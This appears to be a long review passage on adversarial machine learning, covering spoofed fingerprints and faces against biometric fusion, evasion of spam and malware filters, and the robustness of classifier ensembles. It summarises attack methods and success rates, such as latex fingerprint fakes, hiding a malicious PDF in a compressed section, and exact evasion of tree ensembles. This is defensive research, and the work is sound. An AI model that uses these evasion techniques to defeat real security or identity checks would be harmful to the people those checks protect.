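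Such a weak fake can succeed because impostors' fingerprint scores are low and tightly bunched. Suppose they average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while genuine scores average 0.70. A fake of strength 0.15 then averages 0.19, which is far below a typical genuine score but 4.5 standard deviations above the impostor mean. Almost no zero-effort impostor scores that high, so the likelihood ratio strongly favors a genuine user. The exact figure of 0.15 deserves some caution, because Akhtar and colleagues assumed that all the scores follow bell curves, and the result depends heavily on the shape of those curves where there is almost no data.

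### Tests with real fakes

Researchers already knew that physical fake fingerprints could fool single sensors. Akhtar's thesis describes a test by Matsumoto and colleagues in which gelatin fingers fooled eleven commercial sensors more than 60% of the time, even when the researchers made the fingers from prints left on a surface.

In his own experiments, Akhtar used fake fingerprints cast in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, from moulds that the owners had made by pressing their fingers into a soft material. To fake faces, he showed the camera photographs on a laptop screen. Some were the genuine user's test images, and others were personal photos that users had volunteered, similar to those an attacker might find on a social network. He also used a public collection of printed-photo attacks. No data set contained spoofs of both traits from the same people, so he paired faces and fingerprints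 at random, and averaged the results of 25 runs.

With a weighted sum and a threshold meant to accept 1% of impostors, the system accepted 0.73% of the zero-effort impostors in the test data. It accepted 2.17% of impostors who showed a photograph and 64.91% of those who used a latex fingerprint. The likelihood ratio, also set to accept 1%, gave similar results:

| What the impostor fakes | Accepted with the real fake | Accepted with a simulated perfect fake |
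|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, in latex | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| Fingerprint, in silicone | 21.3% | 96.8% |
| Face, from a test image | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Face, from a personal photo | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Latex fingerprint and test image | 66.4% | not reported |
| Silicone fingerprint and personal photo | 20.4% | not reported |

The last two rows contradict the original claim most directly. An impostor who had already faked the fingerprint gained almost nothing by also faking the face. Akhtar did find some benefit from combining traits, since an impostor who faked both was less likely to fool the combined system than to fool either matcher alone.

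The fingerprint rows show that assuming perfect fakes overstates the success of latex fakes by about 30 percentage points and of silicone fakes by about 75. The gap between the two materials is less certain, because the latex and silicone sets contained different numbers of fingers. The fingers' owners cooperated, which probably made these fakes better than most that a thief could produce.

For faces, the plain sum tests the assumption better than the likelihood ratio, which gave the face so little weight that even perfect fakes barely mattered. The sum counts both traits equally. At the same 1% setting, it accepted 15.6% of impostors who displayed a test image, compared with 20.5% for perfect fakes. With personal photos, it accepted only 1.7%, compared with 21.5%. A picture taken in conditions like those of the check was nearly as good as the real face, while an ordinary snapshot helped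 the attacker very little. The snapshot result may no longer hold. Akhtar's matcher compared the positions and appearance of points such as the eyes and nose, and modern face matchers are much less affected by changes in lighting and pose, so a snapshot would probably score higher today.

Giving the face more weight does not solve the problem, because it protects slightly better against latex fingerprints but much worse against photographs. When Akhtar set the plain sum to reject 10% of genuine users, it accepted 44% of latex fingerprints and 33% of the test photographs. The likelihood ratio, set to reject 9% of genuine users, accepted 56% of the fingerprints but only 0.14% of the photographs.

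The extended likelihood ratio, which had done well for Ling and colleagues, made almost no difference here. It accepted 64.7% of latex fingerprints, compared with 64.9% for the ordinary rule. Akhtar's tables show nearly equal spoof acceptance for the extended and standard rules, although he describes the extended rule as significantly worse. Its clearest drawback was at the 0.1% threshold on the silicone data, where it rejected 8.3% of genuine users on average, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary rule. The extended rule's figure varied widely between runs.

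The settings probably explain the disappointing result. Akhtar kept the values that Ling and colleagues chose, which treat the face as easy to fake and the fingerprint as hard. A fingerprint can therefore still multiply the face's ratio by up to about 770. Only a very low ratio for the impostor's own face would cancel that, and a face matcher this inaccurate rarely produces one. Akhtar also left out the sample quality scores.

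### Adding a spoof detector

Another response is to check separately whether each trait is real. Some spoof detectors measure signs of life in a finger, such as a pulse or perspiration. Others look for flaws in the image of a fake, such as missing detail in a fingerprint or the flatness of a photographed face when it moves. A video replayed on a tablet can defeat detectors that check for blinking.

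Akhtar and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 15% for fingerprint detectors in a 2009 international competition. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 15% of fakes and wrongly rejects 15% of genuine fingerprints, independently of the matchers. Putting it in front of a system that accepts 95% of genuine users and 65% of latex fingerprints would reduce the accepted fakes to about 10%, but it would also reduce the accepted genuine users to about 81%.

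A system can reject fewer genuine users by fusing the detector's score with the match score instead of letting the detector reject people outright. A genuine user with an excellent match can then be accepted despite a slightly suspicious detector score. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) reviews several such methods. In one face system, adding a detector cut successful spoofs from roughly nine in ten to roughly one in ten. Another method beat standard classifiers but needed training on the full range of attacks, which is hard to provide because attackers keep finding new materials. Some early detectors, for instance, rejected silicone fingers but accepted gelatin ones, which conduct electricity as skin does.

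Wild and colleagues proposed a fusion rule that depends less on recognising any particular material. Each trait gives a pair of numbers, its match score and its spoof-detection score. The rule finds the median of these pairs, discards any pair more than a distance φ from it, averages the rest and passes the average to a trained classifier. The rule behaves like the median rule when φ is very small and like the sum rule when φ is so large that no pair is discarded.

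Suppose an impostor's match scores are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 with her own traits and 0.95 with one fake. Using match scores alone, a system that averages all four gets 0.425 and accepts her if the threshold is 0.4. The median is 0.275, so with φ at 0.3 the rule discards the fake's score as too far from the median. The other three average 0.25, and the system rejects her. This only works if most of the traits are real. If she fakes three of the four, the rule discards the score from her one real trait. The rule also cannot protect a system with just one face score and one fingerprint score, because two scores are always equally far from their median. It would better suit a system that checks several fingers and a face.

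Chingovska (2015) developed a method for evaluating biometric systems that covers genuine users, zero-effort impostors and spoofing attacks together, because a single false acceptance rate does not distinguish between the last two. Even rare spoofs can account for most false acceptances. At the 0.1% threshold, Akhtar's likelihood ratio system accepted 56% of latex fingerprints. If only one impostor in a hundred used latex and the rest made no effort, the overall false acceptance rate would be about 0.66%, and 85% of the accepted impostors would have used latex.

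### Generated faces and cloned voices

None of these experiments used AI-generated faces or voices, so their acceptance rates do not apply to such fakes, but some of the weaknesses they exposed probably do. Spoof detectors trained on latex, paper and screens detect traces of physical materials. Akhtar lists a separate kind of attack in which someone bypasses the sensor and feeds digital data directly into the system. A generated video delivered this way contains no paper or screen to detect.

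Generated media may also make several traits easier to fake together. An attacker has to obtain and copy a face and a fingerprint separately, but a single online clip of someone speaking contains both a face and a voice to imitate. A system that checks face and voice may therefore take an attacker much less work to fool than one that checks face and fingerprint, even if the two are equally accurate against zero-effort impostors.

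## How ensemble training changes the decision boundary

Averaging the scores of linear classifiers produces a single linear classifier, whose weight for each feature is the mean of the members' weights. Such an ensemble can still be harder to evade than a monolithic classifier, even if the attacker knows every weight, because training the members on random parts of the data changes the weights.

### Five features and two sets of weights

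Suppose a spam message has five features, all present, with weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the filter blocks any message with a total of 4.5 or more. The total is 8. If the spammer removes the first feature, the total falls to 4 and the message gets through. If each feature instead has a weight of 1.6, the total is still 8, but the spammer has to remove three features, because removing two leaves 4.8.

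Training ensemble members on random subspaces can make uneven feature weights more even. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and the strongest feature is left out of the random subsets used to train three of them. The two members trained with it learn a weight of 4 for that feature and 1 for each of the four weaker features. The other three learn a weight of 2 for each weaker feature. The strong feature's average weight is then (4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.6, and each weaker feature's is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.6. Real weights won't match this exactly, but averaging should still shift weight from strong features to weaker ones whenever a few strong features dominate.

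In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed keeping a linear filter's weights as even as possible. Training gives the largest weights to the features that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and spammers can often guess which words those are. One of their methods, averaging, is very similar to Ho's random subspace method. Evening out the weights makes the filter rely less on its most informative features, so it may become less accurate on mail that nobody has manipulated.

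Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had already warned against giving any single feature too much weight. But they thought spreading the weight across features was too generic a remedy, so they designed a learning algorithm based on a game against an opponent who deletes features.

### A measure of evenness

Let F(k) be the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, condensed these shares into one number for a classifier with n features:

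E = 2 / (n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. For the weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which add up to 3.75, so E = 2/4 × (5 − 3.75) = 0.625. For five equal weights, the cumulative shares add up to 3, so E = 2/4 × (5 − 3) = 1.

E is only a rough guide to robustness, because it ignores how far a message is above the threshold. If the threshold were 7 instead of 4.5, removing one feature would be enough with either set of weights. For yes-or-no features, a single change lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight, so the attacker needs at least

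(score − threshold) / largest absolute weight

changes. With a threshold of 4.5 this gives 3.5 / 4, or one change, for the uneven weights, and 3.5 / 1.6, or three changes after rounding up, for the even ones.

### Bagging and random subspaces on spam

In the 2010 study, Biggio and colleagues tested whether random subspaces and bagging produce more even weights, and whether the resulting filters are harder to evade. It was less obvious that bagging would even out the weights, since every member receives all the features. They reasoned that a feature that stands out in the full training set may stand out less in some of the random samples, which would lower its average weight.

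The experiments used the TREC 2007 e-mails to compare single classifiers with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members. They covered two kinds of spam filter, one with 20,000 words as features and one that set the weights of 549 SpamAssassin tests. For each kind, the experiments tested both support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and logistic regression, another linear method. Each subspace member received 30%, 50% or 80% of the features, and each bagging sample was 30%, 50% or 100% of the size of the training set.

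Their measure of performance amounts to the detection rate averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 10%. This is lenient, since few people would use a spam filter that blocks anything like 10% of their legitimate mail. The table gives results without an attack for support vector machines, with ensembles of ten members that each used half of the features or a sample half the size of the training set:

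| Filter | Words: E | Words: detection | SpamAssassin: E | SpamAssassin: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.233 | 99.3% | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| Bagging | 0.263 | 99.7% | 0.154 | 98.5% |
| Random subspaces | 0.239 | 99.3% | 0.314 | 97.0% |
| SpamAssassin's default weights | – | – | 0.601 | 97.4% |

They then simulated a worst-case attacker who knows all the weights. On the word features, bagging made both kinds of classifier harder to evade. Random subspaces slightly helped logistic regression if the ensemble had at least ten members, but never helped the support vector machine, even when they made its weights a little more uniform.

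The results were reversed on SpamAssassin, where random subspaces almost always made the filter harder to evade and bagging made little difference. This is probably because the text classifier's nine tests are strong. A member trained on 30% of the features gets fewer than three of these tests on average, so it has to learn from the others, whereas under bagging every member gets all nine and relies on them. Random subspaces had less room to improve the word filters because their weights were already more even.

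SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers adjust by hand partly to make the filter more robust, were by far the most even. They were also much harder to evade than the weights of the single classifiers. When the attacker could change many features, some of the subspace ensembles matched or beat the default weights without manual adjustment.

In Biggio and colleagues' tables for SpamAssassin, all 18 random subspace ensembles had a lower detection rate without an attack than the corresponding single classifier. The loss was usually under two percentage points, but it was about three for one of the ensembles of support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that random subspaces improved SpamAssassin's accuracy as well as its robustness, which contradicts these results.

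### Attackers who have to guess the weights

The same study simulated two less informed attackers. One had a partly correct ranking of the features, which the researchers produced by swapping randomly chosen pairs. The other changed features in random order. Lowering the average detection rate of logistic regression on word features to 80% took fewer than 20 word changes per message for the worst-case attacker, more than 60 for the partly informed attacker and more than 400 for the random attacker. These figures hold for both the single classifier and its ensembles, so the attacker's knowledge mattered far more than the training method.

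Even weights also help less against an attacker who guesses. In the five-feature example, a spammer who knows the weights needs one removal to evade the uneven filter and three to evade the even one. A spammer who removes features in random order needs 2.8 removals on average to evade the uneven filter, because she often wastes changes on the weak features, and still needs three to evade the even one.

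The SpamAssassin results follow this pattern. The single classifiers were much less robust than the default weights in the worst case, but about as robust against the partly informed attacker and more robust against the random one. Against these last two attackers, ensemble training improved robustness significantly only with random subspaces applied to the support vector machine.

### Even weights without an ensemble

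If the benefit lies in the weights, a designer could train one classifier to have the right weights from the start. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tests this on Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear support vector machine. Its features record such things as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, and the researchers kept the 10,000 most informative. They compared three versions:

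- the ordinary support vector machine
- the average of 50 support vector machines, each trained on 80% of the apps and 50% of the features
- Sec-SVM, a single support vector machine whose training keeps every weight between fixed limits

The largest absolute weights averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary detector, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. At a false positive rate of 1%, a fully informed attacker reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The attacker had to change fifteen features to do the same to Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM also resisted evasion much better than the ensemble. Without an attack, the ensemble had the highest detection rate, above 96%, and Sec-SVM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary detector.

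The ensemble therefore improved on the ordinary detector, but limiting the weights directly gave much more robustness, with a small loss of accuracy.

### Small changes to many features

Counting changed features makes sense for e-mail, where a word is either present or absent. Pixels and byte frequencies can change by small amounts, and an attacker may prefer to alter many of them slightly. The most she can lower a linear score depends on what limits her:

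| Limit on the attacker | Largest fall in the score | Weights 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Five weights of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes add up to 1 | Largest weight | 4 | 1.6 |
| The squares of the changes add up to 1 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 4.47 | 3.58 |
| Each feature changes by at most 1 | Sum of the weights | 8 | 8 |

Even weights reduce the damage by 60% in the first row, by 20% in the second and not at all in the third. The comparison also favours even weights because it keeps the total weight at 8. A filter that relies less on its best features may need a larger total to separate the classes equally well, which would increase the damage when every feature shifts a little.

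In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) used a known result about training on noisy data to match each kind of attacker with a training penalty. Penalising the largest weight evens out the weights and suits defence against an attacker who makes a few large changes. Penalising the sum of squared weights, as an ordinary support vector machine does, suits defence against the attacker in the second row. The best choice against the attacker in the third row is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the weights uneven by setting many of them to zero.

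In tests on spam and PDF malware, where the attacker wanted to change as few features as possible, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight was the most secure. In another test, an image of a handwritten 9 was disguised as an 8. The same classifier was again more secure against large changes to a few pixels, but the ordinary support vector machine was more secure against slight changes to many pixels.

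A single image is weak evidence, but *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) adds some more. The researchers repeatedly removed weights from linear digit classifiers. The classifiers with fewer weights tended to be more robust to small changes in every pixel, until so few weights remained that accuracy on unaltered images suffered. Robustness to changes measured by the sum of their squares stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

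Later theory helps explain why ensembles give only part of the available protection. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) studied large ensembles of linear predictors, each fitted to a random part of the examples and features. They proved that, if the data follow bell curves and the designer chooses the number of features well, the average predicts as accurately as ridge regression, a single model with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives a similar result for large ensembles that use different random features. The squared penalty favours even weights, since it is 20 for the weights 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 but only 12.8 for five weights of 1.6. However, this penalty suits the attacker in the second row, so a designer who expects an attacker to change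 only a few features should do better by limiting the largest weight. These proofs concern regression, so they are only suggestive for spam filters.

### Enclosing the legitimate data

A spammer can get a message past a linear filter that counts some features as evidence of legitimacy, no matter how evenly the filter's weights are spread, by adding hundreds of good words such as "thesis", "invoice" and "rehearsal". The result may look nothing like any legitimate message. Two-class training does not penalise the filter for accepting it, because the training data contain no such messages and the boundary can run anywhere through the empty region.

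A one-class classifier trained on legitimate mail would probably reject the message as unlike its examples. But it doesn't use what is known about spam, and it can be very inaccurate when there are many features. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, combined one-class and two-class classifiers. Their ensemble has three members: a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier trained on legitimate inputs and another trained on malicious inputs. A fourth classifier, also one-class, learns which combinations of the three scores are normal for legitimate inputs, and the system flags anything else. An attacker can therefore fail because the two-class member gives her message a lower spam score than real mail ever gets.

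The researchers tested the design on spam, using 500 words as features, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. In the PDF test, the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them can break the file. The attacks were adaptive. A fully informed attacker used the slope of the whole ensemble's score to choose her changes, and a less informed one attacked a copy she had trained on a smaller data set labelled by the real system.

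Without an attack, the ensemble detected about as much spam as the two-class classifier at false positive rates of up to 1%, while the one-class classifiers did very badly. As the attackers changed more words, the two-class classifier's detection rate fell sharply, while the ensemble's fell more slowly. On PDF files, the ensemble was slightly less accurate than the two-class classifier before the attack but clearly better than all its members during it. With enough added keywords, even the one-class classifiers did better than the two-class classifier.

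This is better evidence than most earlier tests of ensembles, because the attacks targeted the ensemble itself, but it may still overstate the benefit. The one-class members compare an input with stored examples, and their scores are almost flat far from those examples, so an attacker who follows the slope can get stuck where a more thorough search would succeed. The comparison also left out linear classifiers with evenly distributed or limited weights. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020), in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection through one-and-a-half-class multiple classification*, later applied the design to detecting doctored images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly and where evenly distributed weights are least likely to help.

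Another way to stop added features from hiding an attack is to let no feature lower the score, but such a detector can't use evidence that an input is legitimate. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite a loss of about 13% in detection for an earlier malware detector of this type. Their own Android detector learns a set of measurements for each feature of an app, keeps the highest value of each measurement across all the features, and combines these values using weights that cannot be negative. Adding a feature can't lower any of these maximums, so it can't lower the score. The researchers simulated attackers who inserted up to 100 fragments of harmless apps into each piece of malware. They reported that none of five kinds of attack evaded the detector, even when the attacker had full knowledge of it, and that it matched the best existing detectors when nobody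 attacked. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker may still lower the score by removing a feature, as when a spammer writes "p1lls" instead of "pills".

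## Whether members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs

An ensemble is no harder to evade than a single classifier if the same change to an input fools every member. Designers try to prevent this by choosing diverse members, but they usually measure diversity on inputs that no attacker has modified.

### Ordinary errors and errors under attack

Members can complement each other well on ordinary inputs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (*Diversity for Security*) collected 1,599 malware samples with decoy machines over 178 days and sent them to 32 antivirus products. Their analysis suggested that using more than one product significantly improves detection. But presumably nobody had written those samples to evade several products at once.

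*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that researchers developed and tested the usual diversity measures on inputs drawn independently from one distribution, but attackers don't choose inputs that way. Suppose one spam filter errs only on very short messages and another only on long newsletters. They never err on the same ordinary message, so they look very diverse. But if both rely on the word "pills", a spammer who writes "p1lls" can still get past both.

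### How shared failures limit an OR rule

When an attacker evades each of three members 30% of the time and they fail independently, an OR rule lets through 2.7% of attacks. Now suppose that 20% of attacks evade all three members for a shared reason, such as text inside a picture that none of them can read. Each member still misses 30% of attacks overall, so it misses (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 12.5% of the remaining attacks. If the members fail independently on those, an OR of n members lets through

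0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

| Members | Let through if all failures are independent | Let through if 20% of attacks evade everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

The second member provides nearly all of the benefit. Further members keep adding false alarms, and they cannot bring the rate below 20% unless they lack the shared weakness.

Even 20% is too optimistic against an adaptive attacker. Once she discovers that pictures work, she can put her text in a picture every time, and all her messages get through.

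A designer can look for shared failures by measuring transfer, which is how often attacks that evade one member also evade another. In this example, the rate is 71%. It would be 30% if the members failed independently.

### Why separately trained members fail together

Members often share the program that extracts their features. PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees grown on random parts of the training data and features. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested it on 100 harmless PDF files that each contained a complete malicious PDF in a compressed section. The online version of PDFrate did not decompress such sections, and for 81 of the files at least three quarters of its trees voted "benign". When the researchers extracted the hidden PDF, the same forest scored it 100% malicious. More trees would not have helped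 with the compressed files, because no tree received features from the hidden PDF's contents.

Members with complete evidence can still learn the same shortcuts. Suppose two linear filters are trained on different samples of mail. The first gives the five features of a spam message weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the second gives them weights of 3.6, 1.4, 1, 1 and 1. The message scores 8 on each filter, and both block messages that score at least 4.5. Removing the first feature lowers the scores to 4 and 4.4, so a spammer who knows only one filter gets past both. Both filters give the first feature the most weight because it does separate spam from legitimate mail.

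For neural networks, the gradient plays the part of the weights. It gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest. If an attacker moves an input a short distance ε in the direction that lowers member A's score fastest, the two members' scores fall by about

A: ε × |g_A|  B: ε × |g_B| × cos θ

where |g_A| and |g_B| are the lengths of the gradients and θ is the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, the attack on A works on B too. If they are at right angles, it barely affects B.

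Attackers who practise on a substitute classifier depend on this similarity. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they assume inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the defence.

### Finding the smallest change that fools a forest

Gradient attacks do not work on decision trees because the score stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Smutz and Stavrou considered such attacks on random forests impractical because the forests' decision boundaries are extremely complex and partly random. But *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presents another method, which finds the smallest change to an input that evades the classifier.

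Each tree's questions, such as whether a pixel's brightness is below 0.4, lead to a leaf with a numerical value. The ensemble adds up the values from all its trees, and the sign of the total decides the class. Kantchelian and colleagues gave every question a variable p, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every leaf a variable l, equal to 1 if the input reaches it. They then imposed three conditions:

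- The answers must be consistent, so a pixel below 0.2 must also be below 0.4.
- The input must reach exactly one leaf in each tree, the one to which the answers lead.
- The total v₁l₁ + v₂l₂ + …, where each v is a leaf's value, must change sign.

A standard optimisation program then finds the solution closest to the original input. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method is fast for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, but the program solved the problem in an acceptable time for the ordinary ensembles they tried.

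Researchers tested how easily several models could be fooled, using 784-pixel images of handwritten 2s and 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of test images, and a random forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20%. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. On 100 images that every model had classified correctly, the tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to fool, measured by either the number of pixels changed or the size of the changes. The two linear classifiers had error rates of 1.5%, but the attacker had to change an image more to fool them.

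The researchers could find the smallest change that fooled the trees and the linear models, but could only approximate it for the neural network and a support vector machine, so those two may look more robust than they are. The experiment shows that a vote among many trees can be very fragile, but without a single decision tree for comparison, it does not show whether the vote was easier or harder to fool than one tree.

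The researchers strengthened the boosted ensemble with a method they called adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible, then trained the new tree on both the original and the altered images. In 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The new ensemble had a test error of 0.20% and was the most robust model in the study when robustness was measured by the number of changed pixels.

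The trees trained on attack examples had learned to resist that attack but had become more sensitive to others. They were easier to fool than the original ensemble with small changes spread over many pixels. Their score for changed pixels is also less certain, because the exact search had not finished after a day and the researchers reported the best attack found in an hour.

### Combining weak defences

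Researchers have proposed many detectors for images that an attacker has altered to fool a neural network. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak detectors could produce a strong one. They combined three detectors with an OR rule, which rejects an image if any detector flags it. They used images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

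Distortion here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Fooling the unprotected network took an average distortion of 0.11. Fooling the network and all three detectors took 0.18, which is about 60% more but still invisible. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in such an image, a distortion of 0.18 would change each value by less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

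He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the attacker's work easier. They built attacks on each detector alone and tried them on the others, which they named after their developers:

| Attack built against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector adds very little to Gong's and Metzen's, since it misses over 90% of the images that fool either of them. Those two fail together only about half the time, so transfer is just part of the explanation.

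An attacker can search for an image that fools all the detectors at once, rather than attack one and hope that the result works on the rest. He et al. did this by treating the highest of the three detector scores as a single score and lowering it until no detector raised an alarm. Low transfer rates show that an attack built against one detector seldom happens to fool another, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard a joint attack is.

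*ATHENA* (2020) argues for using many more weak defences. It trains each classifier on images altered in a particular way and applies the same alteration to each new image before classifying it. It found that two or three alterations that work against every attacker are hard to pick, but that a larger and more varied set could cover more of the gaps. This is a reasonable objection to generalising from He and colleagues' three detectors. But a new member helps only if it lacks the weaknesses of the existing ones, and an adaptive attacker can include it in her search.

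### Training neural networks to be diverse

A designer can train networks together and reward them for differing, instead of training them separately and hoping that they differ. Rewarding different mistakes would encourage some accurate networks to be wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore rewarded differences only in the probabilities that the networks give to wrong classes.

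For each training image, their method removes the correct class from each network's list of probabilities and scales the rest into a vector of length 1. If M is the table with these vectors as columns, the ensemble's diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two networks, it equals 1 − cos² θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. Suppose both networks give a picture of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog". One gives 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, and the other gives 0.1 each to plane, truck and cat. The vectors are at right angles, so the diversity is 1. If the second network chose car, frog and cat instead, the cosine would be 2/3 and the diversity 0.56.

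Training minimises

(sum of the networks' ordinary losses) − α·H − β·log(ED)

where H is the entropy of the average prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread over more classes. Without H, the networks would do best by giving the correct class a probability of 1, leaving nothing for the diversity term to act on.

The idea is that if an attack pushes one network from "dog" towards "frog", the others should lean towards different wrong answers. This cannot help a spam filter or any other two-class detector, because with only one wrong class, all the vectors are identical and the diversity is always 0.

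Pang and colleagues compared three ways of training an ensemble of three networks on CIFAR-10. They attacked the ensembles with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that most increases the error, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that succeeds. The table gives the share of images classified correctly:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Entropy term only | Entropy and diversity |
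|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Gradient descent, each value changed by up to 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| Gradient descent, each value changed by up to 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, strongest setting | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

Against gradient descent attacks, the entropy term alone provided about four fifths of the improvement. Pang and colleagues noted that this term also made the networks more diverse, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of entropy from that of diversity. They reported that attacks transferred less between the networks.

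But Pang and colleagues' gradient attack took only ten steps, so the higher accuracy could mean either that the ensemble resisted attack or that the attack stopped too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including this ensemble and another called EMPIR. They designed an attack for each and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They traced the problem with Pang and colleagues' evaluation to how it had searched for attacks, a category that covers unsuitable search methods and too few steps or repetitions. They did not call the underlying techniques worthless, but argued that any claimed benefit needs support from a strong adaptive test.

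Later methods target the shared weaknesses more directly. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes one of them, DVERGE (2020), which trains each network on images that fool the others. If network A labels a slightly altered image of a cat as "dog", network B is trained to label that image as "cat", so B should learn not to rely on whatever caused A's error.

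TRS (2021) aims for "gradient diversity and model smoothness", according to its full title as listed in the references of *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023). Gradient diversity makes the networks sensitive to changes in different directions. Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a network's behaviour only close to one input. If the gradients change sharply a short distance away, two networks whose gradients differ at the original image may still share a weakness nearby.

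Even perfect gradient diversity has limited value against an attacker who targets every network at once. Suppose the gradients of K networks are constant, equally steep and at right angles to each other. To lower every score by the same amount, the attacker combines K equal steps at right angles, which moves the input √K times as far as lowering one score would. She needs 1.7 times the distortion for three networks and 3.2 times for ten. If each network uses separate features and distortion is added up over every feature she changes, she needs K times as much. If the only limit is how far each feature can move, she can change them all at once, and the extra networks do not make evasion harder.

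### Tests on network traffic and spam

Most of this work on neural networks uses images, where an attacker can alter any pixel. In security data, an attacker also has to keep the malware working or the network traffic valid. Attackers can also combine methods. In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) proposed a mixture of attacks against ensemble malware detectors.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, made a broader comparison, with 12 detectors, 15 attacks and five data sets covering network intrusions, malware and spam. They tested ensembles of neural networks, of trees and of both. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the CIC-IDS2017 network traffic. ZOO estimates gradients by sending many slightly different inputs, while the boundary and HopSkipJump attacks use only the detector's decisions:

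| Detector | ZOO | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 2.3% | 65.1% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 39.2% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Single decision tree | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 22.0% | 87.9% | 97.7% |
| Ensemble of tree models | 50.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble | 49.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | 3.4% | 4.4% | 39.8% |

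The ensemble of neural networks resisted two of the attacks slightly better than the single network but did much worse against ZOO. The tree ensemble did worse than XGBoost against all three attacks. Two attacks almost always evaded the detector that combined trees with neural networks, even though one might expect those two kinds of model to fail on different inputs.

Logistic regression, a single linear model, did best overall in these columns, but another attack that changes only a few features fooled it 98% of the time. It was also less precise. Judging by the detection scores, about 15% of its alarms were false, compared with about 3% for the tree ensemble.

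Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains her own substitute models and averages attacks on them. About 60% of these attacks transferred to XGBoost, the tree ensemble and the mixed ensemble, but fewer than 10% transferred to the single neural network and the ensemble of neural networks. Members of different types can therefore have quite different weaknesses. The mixed ensemble did not benefit from this difference, perhaps because the tree models' errors decided the result under its fusion rule.

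In another test, the attacker adjusted the weight given to each of several attack methods according to which worked best against the target. This adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against all three kinds of ensemble.

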